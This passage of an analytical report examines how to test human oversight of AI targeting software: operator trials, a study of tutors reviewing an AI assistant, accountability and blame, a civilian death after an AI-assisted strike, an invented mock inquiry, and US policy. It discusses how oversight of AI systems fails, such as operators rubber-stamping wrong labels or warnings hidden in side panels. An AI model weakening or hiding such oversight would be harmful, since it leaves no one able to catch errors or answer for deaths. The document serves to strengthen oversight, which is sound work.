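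Explanations do not reliably help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs make people question the software's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or take a lot of effort to understand can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A heatmap on a busy operator's screen could have both problems.

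These experiments show least about how accountability affects operators. West Point cadets earned a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course points for completing the survey, however well they did, and the German soldiers could win a voucher. Nobody had to justify a mistake to a superior. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn of "moral buffering", in which people defer to a system because it lets them share the guilt if things go wrong. An operator who expects an inquiry might check more carefully, or might follow the software because its recommendation is an easy excuse. The operator's response could depend largely on whether the force's investigators accept that excuse.

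### From the simulator to a war

All of these results come from people at a desk. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* quotes a warning from the safety researcher David Woods, who credits it to Doyle and Alderson, that modern simulation tools make it "relatively easy to demonstrate almost anything, provided that conditions are made sufficiently idealized". A system has to be robust enough to close the gap between the demonstration and real use. Schraagen uses the warning to counter exaggerated fears of AI weapons, since a drone that works in peacetime trials may fail in a war. The warning applies equally to reassuring demonstrations of human control.

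The most obvious difference is that nobody dies in a simulation. Fear could narrow an operator's attention to the vehicle that seems most dangerous, while knowing that a click will kill someone could make the same operator check more carefully. The experiments can't show which effect is stronger. They were also short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20, so neither can show how operators perform late in a long shift.

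The enemy in these experiments did not try to deceive anyone. Some Australian cadets found the clips unrealistic because the attacker was always obvious, and expected a real opponent to be stealthier. The researchers also assigned wrong labels at random, so a person who looked carefully could often notice them. A real enemy would look for errors that both the software and the operator would miss. For example, a farm lorry with pipes under a tarpaulin could fool both. In such cases, a human check adds much less than the operator's success with random errors would suggest.

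Real operators also work in a team. Schraagen notes that targeting can involve hundreds of people over months, and that the people who designate targets are often not the ones who fly the drone. An operator who doubts a target may have to contradict a headquarters that has already approved it. In the experiments, each participant decided alone and could refuse without annoying a colleague.

Two Patriot accidents during the Iraq war show how much a test of one person at one screen can leave out. In 2003, the American air defence system shot down friendly aircraft on two occasions, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The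 organisation's established practice of relying on the automated settings by default made this worse.

This fits the laboratory findings on commission errors. But no participant in the aircraft survey had inherited a unit's habits or had to decide whether to switch the system out of automatic mode. To reproduce the Patriot accidents, testers would have to bring in a whole crew with its usual settings and procedures, without correcting them first. Two accidents also cannot show how often crews caught such errors, because that would require records of the occasions when nothing went wrong.

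Operators may also reject correct information. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress, according to Kahn and colleagues. Puscas's criticism of the display may help explain why the correct data did not convince them. A trial that included only wrong recommendations would not reveal this weakness, so it also needs correct ones that the situation makes hard to believe.

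Finally, the software's performance may change after the trial. An update can remove a weakness that operators have learned to watch for and introduce another they don't know about. War can also make the software less reliable without any update. Schraagen quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's argument that AI depends on plentiful data and stable collective judgements, which are hard to find in a war. If the enemy starts to use a new truck, both the recognition model and the operators' knowledge of its mistakes are out of date.

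### Three months of checking an AI

Few researchers have followed people who oversee an AI as part of their regular work. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) did so for three months. The eight participants were tutors for a statistics course at a German university, and 159 students in the course used an AI assistant for exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five of the students' chats a week, identify undesirable answers and explain what the assistant should have done.

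The tutors soon found the work repetitive. They called it "boring" and "tedious", and one eventually did not want to read any more. They brought up the task less and less in their weekly meetings. The workload was manageable, but they doubted it achieved anything because they could not see whether their comments changed the assistant.

Only one tutor's answers showed a growing sense of competence between the fifth and ninth weeks, and some tutors felt less competent than before. The tutors also struggled to agree on what a good answer was. One noticed that the same thing had seemed to be a problem in one chat and the opposite in another. Nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, and Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can make that decision for the people in charge.

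In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could choose which chats to review, discuss them with each other and receive comments on their own feedback. They also used the tutors' earlier comments to change the assistant's instructions. Afterwards, all but one of the tutors felt more competent, and they valued the contact with their colleagues. But they still doubted that their comments mattered, and they rated the work somewhat less tolerable than before, perhaps because their own courses were becoming more demanding.

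An operator who refuses targets can easily end up in the same position. If nobody reports back whether the vehicle was a missile truck or a farm lorry, the operator cannot learn from the decision and may stop caring about it. A half-day trial is unlikely to show this, because the task is new, observers are watching, and the operator knows it will end soon. To measure the effect, testers could plant a few errors in months of ordinary training shifts and compare operators' performance in the first weeks with the last.

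The tutor study is limited as evidence about weapons. Tutors reviewed conversations afterwards and could not stop an answer before a student saw it. No lives depended on their reviews, and eight people are too few for statistical conclusions. The study also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors missed. Bored people may still be accurate, but it would be risky to assume this of someone who approves strikes.

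### When failing a simulation is enough

All these differences between a simulator and war don't give the supplier of a system that fails a trial good grounds to dismiss the result. If rested operators with clear pictures, no enemy fire and no deliberate deception still confirm most of the wrong labels, there is little reason to expect better results in war, which would take away these advantages. Such a result would refute the claim of control, although a good result under the same conditions would not confirm it.

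The reply works only if the simulation was easier than the real job in the ways that matter. Some differences make a simulation harder, or at least make people behave worse in it:

| Difference from real use | Likely effect on operators in the simulation |
|---|---|
| No danger, little fatigue | They do better |
| The enemy does not adapt to them | They do better |
| Errors are more frequent | They are more alert and do better |
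| Nobody dies if they are wrong | Unclear: they may be calmer or more careless |
| Poor or artificial images | They do worse |
| Little training on the interface | They do worse |

Even if the cadets in the Australian experiment did shoot 42 per cent of the unarmed people, that would not be enough to show that gunners with remote weapons cannot tell cameras from rifles. Of the 81 cadets, 71 had never operated such a weapon, and 68 had played shooting games, which may have encouraged them to click. The camera's odd shape also made the task harder. A supplier could fairly object that trained gunners would do better with real people in front of them. To answer that objection, testers would have to repeat the experiment with trained gunners, more ordinary objects and a convincing reason not to shoot.

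Some failures are much harder to dismiss, such as a full check that takes longer than the mission allows, or an interface that never shows the information that would reveal the error. An operator's courage or battlefield experience cannot make up for these, so the supplier would have to change the screen, the deadline or the claim.

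## Testing whether someone can answer for a strike

Even operators who do well in a trial will let some wrong strikes through, and someone then has to answer for them. Testers need a different exercise to find out in advance whether anyone could answer for such a strike. An operator may press the button freely but lack the knowledge or power that would make blame fair. Several people may also have had real control over a strike, with records too poor to show which of them failed.

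### When blame is fair

*Accountability and Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum, 2020) distinguishes accountability from blame. People are accountable if they have to explain what they did, and blameworthy only if they did something wrong without a justification or excuse. An operator who approves a strike on a farm lorry should always have to explain the decision, but the explanation may show that somebody else deserves the blame.

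Verdiesen and colleagues take three conditions for blame from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel:

- **Capacity:** the person is able to act responsibly.
- **Causality:** something the person did or failed to do contributed to the outcome.
- **Wrongdoing:** there are grounds to suspect that the person did something wrong or could have prevented it. It is then up to that person to show that he or she is not to blame.

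The operator nearly always meets the causality condition, because they pressed the button. An engineer who removed a warning months earlier also meets it. The wrongdoing condition makes good records important for the operator's defence, because without them an operator who never saw a warning may be unable to prove it.

Accountability also requires someone to answer to. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration whose definition Verdiesen and colleagues adopt, calls this a forum. It may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or the public. A court can punish a person only with proof about that particular person. Journalists can question anyone but cannot compel an answer. Bovens doubts that answering to the public is full accountability, because the public cannot impose sanctions. Because forums differ in these ways, testers should decide which one they are simulating.

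### Who should answer

Koch wants a distinct "somebody" always to be responsible, while Hälterlein and Weber object to holding operators fully responsible for errors they did not cause alone. These positions are compatible if other people are responsible instead of the operator or share responsibility with the operator. But an air force could satisfy Koch's condition just by writing a name on a form, so testers have to check whether the named person had the information and authority to prevent the error.

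The doctrine of command responsibility makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. It fits this case badly because it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. Software cannot commit a crime, and an operator who makes an honest mistake usually has not committed one. The commander may still be directly responsible for an order, such as an order to use software in a town despite a report that it fails there.

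President Trump's memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), states that commanders, directors and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" at every level of command. These officials must therefore give an explanation, but they may not know enough to do so.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warns that blame tends to fall on the nearest human, whom she calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technical system at the operator's expense. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots, although automation and confusing displays had contributed. An extra confirmation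 button can make this worse, because it records another human decision without giving the human more knowledge.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes human judgement as spread over three groups. Developers choose the training data and design the interface, commanders decide where, when and against what to use the weapon, and operators guide it, observe it and stop it if necessary. In some ways operators have the least control, and the limits a commander sets on a mission can matter more than a last-minute intervention. Commanders need a thorough understanding of the risks, though they do not have to be programmers.

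This is more realistic than imagining one person with a button, but it also makes it easier for everyone to blame someone else. The developer can say that the commander chose to use the system, the commander can say that the operator approved the target, and the operator can say that the software recommended it. Just Security proposes that states specify who makes which judgement, where and when. Testers can then check whether they can still use that specification to identify who is responsible after a bad strike.

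Verdiesen and colleagues divide oversight into a grid of three layers (the technology, the people working with it, and the institutions that govern both) and three periods (before, during and after use). When they filled the grid with existing Dutch military procedures, they found two main gaps for autonomous weapons. Testers can use the nine boxes as a checklist. In the box for institutions after use, for instance, they would ask whether any investigating body has the right to see the supplier's records.

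Verdiesen (2024), in *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, prefers "oversight" to "meaningful human control", partly because she holds that nobody can intervene once an autonomous weapon has been launched. That claim is too general, since operators can divert or abort some weapons in flight. Where they cannot, people have to influence the strike during planning and learn from evaluating it afterwards. Her dissertation simulates a process for each of these two stages.

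### A death that the US military could not connect to its software

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States carried out more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), confirmed that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets, according to Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*. One strike hit a parked car in the Iraqi city of al-Qaim and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The US military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

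Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian casualties, and The Independent asked CENTCOM whether AI had caused the error. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes two answers from the same spokesperson. One was that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used" in the targeting. The other was "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85" that Moore had described.

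The answers are compatible if the investigators never looked at the software, which is quite likely. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that they have not examined the technology used to choose the target. If the investigators didn't look at the software, "no indication" is very weak evidence. The answers do not show that AI contributed to al-Rawi's death. They also do not show that the US military never records its use of AI, because the spokesperson was talking about one strike.

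Even the official death count is hard to match to a strike. The incident file in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* cites a report in which the military admits two civilian deaths but does not specify whether they occurred in Iraq or in a separate incident in Syria on the same day.

An armed force could record the use of AI without much difficulty. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the AI targeting project Maven, said his agency had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. If this disclosure stayed with a target from the first detection to the strike file, a spokesperson could answer the question about al-Rawi in minutes.

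The file should also contain a reason. Airwars describes a declassified document on a 2017 strike that killed two civilians, in which the recorded reason for the attack was the vehicle's high speed. That was a poor reason, but because someone wrote it down, outsiders could criticise it years later. That would have been much harder if the record had contained only the figure "91 per cent".

### How to run a mock inquiry

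In a mock inquiry, investigators try to explain a simulated strike from its records. The testers know what happened, so they can mark the investigators' answers, which is impossible after most real strikes.

1. **Seed a wrongful strike.** The testers can use one that an operator let through during the trial. They write down the true sequence of events, including what appeared on each screen, and lock the account away.
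2. **Keep only the records that the real system would keep.** The testers remove the eye-tracking data and their own video of the operator, because nobody would have them after a real strike.
3. **Choose investigators who did not see the mission.** A suitable team might be a military lawyer, an officer from another unit and an engineer who did not work on the product. They also receive files on a few correct strikes, and the testers remove the outcome from every file. People who know that a decision ended badly tend to think its risks were obvious (hindsight bias).
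4. **Ask the same questions about every strike.** What did the machine show, and to whom? Who knew about the weakness that caused the error? Who could have stopped the strike, how, and until when? Who had set the time limit and the decision threshold?
5. **Interview the participants.** This comes after the investigators have written a first account from the records alone, so that the testers can see how much depends on memory.
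6. **Compare the findings with the true account.** "The records do not settle this" is the right answer to some questions, and a confident wrong answer is worse.

Finding out who knew what often means looking beyond the person who gave the order. In 2019 an American ground commander in Syria authorised air strikes after receiving confirmation that no civilians were in the area, according to *Mistakes in War* (2024). An investigator would need to know who gave that confirmation and what they had looked at.

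### One strike, five roles and a missing entry

This invented case returns to the missile truck whose marker jumps to a farm lorry. An earlier trial found that operators need 25 seconds for a full check. The investigators reconstruct the following timeline:

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before | The supplier's engineer reports that markers can jump between vehicles that pass close to each other, and adds a "track uncertain" warning | Test report |
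| Two days before | An update moves the warning to a side panel that operators can close; a procurement official accepts it without a new trial | Update record, signature |
| 09:00:00 | The commander allows 20 seconds for each decision and orders operators to refuse when in doubt | Written order |
| 14:02:10 | The software labels a vehicle "missile truck, 91 per cent" | Recognition log |
| 14:02:55 | An analyst checks the photograph and correctly confirms the label | Analyst's log |
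| 14:09:30 | The marker jumps to the farm lorry | Sudden change of speed in the tracking log |
| 14:09:31 | The software issues the warning "track uncertain" | Software log |
| 14:11:00 | The recommendation to strike appears on the operator's screen | Screen log |
| 14:11:12 | The operator presses "Approve" | Button log |
| 14:11:30 | The missile launches; the operator can divert it until 14:13:30 | Weapon log |
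| 14:14:00 | The missile hits the lorry | Weapon log, drone video |

They then work through the people involved:

| Role | What the person knew | What the person could have done | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Markers can jump | Report it and add a warning, which the engineer did | No evidence of wrongdoing |
| Procurement official | The update moved the warning | Demand a new trial | Accepted a change to a safety warning without evidence |
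| Commander | A full check takes 25 seconds, according to a trial report the commander had signed for | Allow more time | Made full checks impossible |
| Analyst | The vehicle was a missile truck at 14:02 | Nothing after handing over the target | No evidence of wrongdoing |
| Operator | Unclear | Refuse within 20 seconds, or divert the missile | Open |

The software log records that the program issued the warning, but the finding on the operator is unresolved because no log records whether the side panel was open at 14:11.

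If the panel was open, the words "track uncertain" were on the screen for 12 seconds before the operator pressed "Approve". The operator could have read them without doing a full check, and the orders were to refuse when in doubt. Some blame would be fair, though the commander's time limit would reduce it. A log entry showing that the panel was open would not prove that the operator read the warning, only that he or she had the chance.

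If the panel was closed, this recommendation looked exactly like a correct one, so the operator had no reason to refuse it or divert the missile. Blaming the operator would make him or her a moral crumple zone. The investigators would then concentrate on the official who accepted the update, and on who closed the panel and why. If the panel closes automatically whenever a new recommendation arrives, the supplier has to explain that design choice.

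The operator may remember the panel as closed. That could be true, but a frightened operator might say so even if it had been open. A few bytes of data would show which it was, so the supplier should log the state of every panel or, better, record the whole screen, and the testers should then repeat the inquiry. The findings on the commander and the official do not depend on the missing log entry, so an air force could not use it as a reason to drop the whole case.

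### Checking the investigators

Investigators may also blame the operator out of habit. To check for this, the testers wait until the supplier has fixed the log, then make two versions of the file that differ only in whether the panel is open or closed. They give each version to six teams.

| | Panel open | Panel closed |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that hold the operator mainly responsible | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

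Here the teams' findings depend on the evidence. Six of the twelve teams blame the operator. If the panel made no difference, the chance that at least five of these six had the open version would be 37 in 924, or 4 per cent. If five of the six teams with each version blamed the operator, their verdict would not depend on what the operator could have known. The air force would then have to change its inquiries, because a better log cannot help an operator whom investigators blame regardless of the evidence.

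Twelve teams are expensive, so most programmes will probably manage two or three. Two are enough to reveal a serious problem if they read the same file independently and name different people.

### What the people who accept the system have to go on

Legal reviewers are among the first to examine a system that someone must eventually sign off on. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, states must determine whether the protocol or other international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A Just Security article argues that reviewers cannot determine this for AI weapons without examining design choices such as the training data. If a weapon is lawful only because an operator will tell lorries from missile trucks, the share of wrong labels that operators reject in the trial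 is also evidence for the legal review.

A legal review assesses whether a weapon is lawful, so a system can pass even if nobody could reconstruct a strike afterwards. A government may also decide that decision-support software is not a weapon and needs no review, even if the software selects which objects people see.

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely. Designers must build these systems so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, and trained operators must be able to understand the interface. Changes to a system require new tests to check that its safety features still work. Those who authorise, direct or operate the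 weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

These duties are sensible, but the word "appropriate" doesn't give testers a standard for passing or failing a system. It is also doubtful whether the directive applies to software such as Maven, which recommends targets for people to attack with other weapons. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can hardly judge how well the rules work.

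The directive is also about to change. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome* relays a Washington Post report that officials were still working on the update after the UN talks in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement, so the January 2023 version is still the one to test against.

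In a letter to the defence secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the revision compressed testing or limited human judgement. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that another senator, Mark Kelly, added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force. A mock inquiry would show whether "ultimate human responsibility" can be traced to a specific person.

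In Europe, reviewers can use the European Defence Agency's work on trustworthy AI and the model requirements from NATO's research group. They should ask whether the participants in a trial had as little practice as real operators will have, and reject a file if the time people need is still left blank. Boardman and McNeish apply human involvement to the system's whole life cycle, so the review must continue after the system is signed off for deployment.

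### What a reviewer should demand

A reviewer should ask for the following before signing:

- The criteria and pass marks, with proof that the testers fixed them before the trial.
- The results of every trial, including failed ones, and the list of seeded errors.
- A list of the people who make each judgement, from the choice of training data to the approval of a strike, with the information each of them receives.
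- The report of a mock inquiry, including the questions that the records could not answer.
- A sample log. It should contain the versions of the software and the recognition model, the threshold, the orders in force, everything that appeared on the screen, and what each person opened and pressed.
- A rule on who keeps the logs, for how long, and who can demand them. The supplier and the unit that carried out the strike should not be able to alter them.

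New Pentagon guidance on software covers a small part of this. It requires teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and important datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These records help explain how developers made a program, but an investigator also needs to know which version was running at the time of the strike.

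Reviewers also need the freedom to refuse. A Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 is meant to speed up the approval of systems that defend against drones. Any official who rejects a request to use one must provide a signed explanation, and legal reviews of such weapons should take no more than 10 days once the necessary information arrives, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Delay can cause deaths when drones are attacking a base, but requiring an explanation only for refusals gives officials an incentive to approve, just like an operator who can approve with one click but must justify every refusal. It would be fairer to require a signed explanation for approvals as well.

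### Which changes call for a new test

Under the same memo, the services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This is reasonable as long as "material" includes changes to people's work. Moving a warning to a side panel might be a quick software change that leaves the weapon itself untouched, but it could cause an operator to miss their only reason to refuse.

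| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New recognition model or training data | Operators' knowledge of the software's mistakes | Operator trial with new seeded errors |
| Different decision threshold | The number of detections and the time for each | Time calculation, then operator trial |
| A warning, button or explanation moves or disappears | What operators notice | Operator trial of that screen, mock inquiry |
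| New region, enemy vehicle or amount of civilian traffic | The share of detections that are correct | Operator trial with a new scenario |
| Shorter deadline, longer shifts or more drones per operator | The time for a full check | Time calculation, then operator trial |
| The operator can only veto strikes instead of approving them | Safety when the operator does nothing | Everything |
| New log format, supplier or chain of command | Investigators' ability to find out who knew what | Mock inquiry |

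A commander can sometimes make the change from approval to veto by switching operating modes, without any new software. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine anticipates such a change and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them.

Small updates can also add up. If a supplier makes twenty changes in a year and each seems too minor to retest, operators end the year using a version that nobody has tested. Reviewers can guard against this by making trial results expire after a fixed period, such as one year, regardless of what has changed.

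A real strike can also show that a system needs retesting. If investigators cannot establish whether software helped to select a target, as happened after al-Rawi's death, the system has failed to support a real inquiry. The armed force should then fix the record-keeping and run a mock inquiry before it relies on the system again.
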